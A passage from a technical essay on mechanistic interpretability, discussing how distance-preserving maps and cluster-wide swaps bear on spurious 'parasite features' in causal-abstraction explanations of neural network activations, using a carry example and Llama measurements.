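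One condition from the general theory does restrict φ. The composition theorem for Wasserstein distance requires maps to be short, meaning that they never increase distances. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a restriction of this kind when it defines representations through linear maps of norm at most 1. If both φ and φ⁻¹ must be short, φ preserves all distances, so it can only be a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift. This excludes the nonlinear maps and the map (c, s−c), but it depends on ordinary distance between activations being meaningful.

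Even rotations can produce parasite features. In the example, suppose the two values of c are g apart. Swapping along a direction halfway between c and s changes s by g/2, so the swap works if g is at least 2. Sutter and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for rotations, under stricter assumptions than for linear maps.

A better safeguard in this case is to vary the cluster. The parasite feature works only because the swap replaces c and leaves s−c unchanged. Swapping both coordinates replaces c but keeps s at 0, so the answer doesn't change and the explanation fails. The measurements on Llama suggest the same result, because all ordinary inputs, with or without a carry, lie in a region of the plane where the answer stays the same. For a genuine feature, such as the number of a sentence's subject, the inputs lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs, so swapping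 the whole plane should still work. None of the definitions requires an abstraction to still hold after the cluster is changed. Each definition applies to one choice of clusters at a time, and even those that require a cluster for every low-level variable allow s−c to be placed in the answer's cluster.
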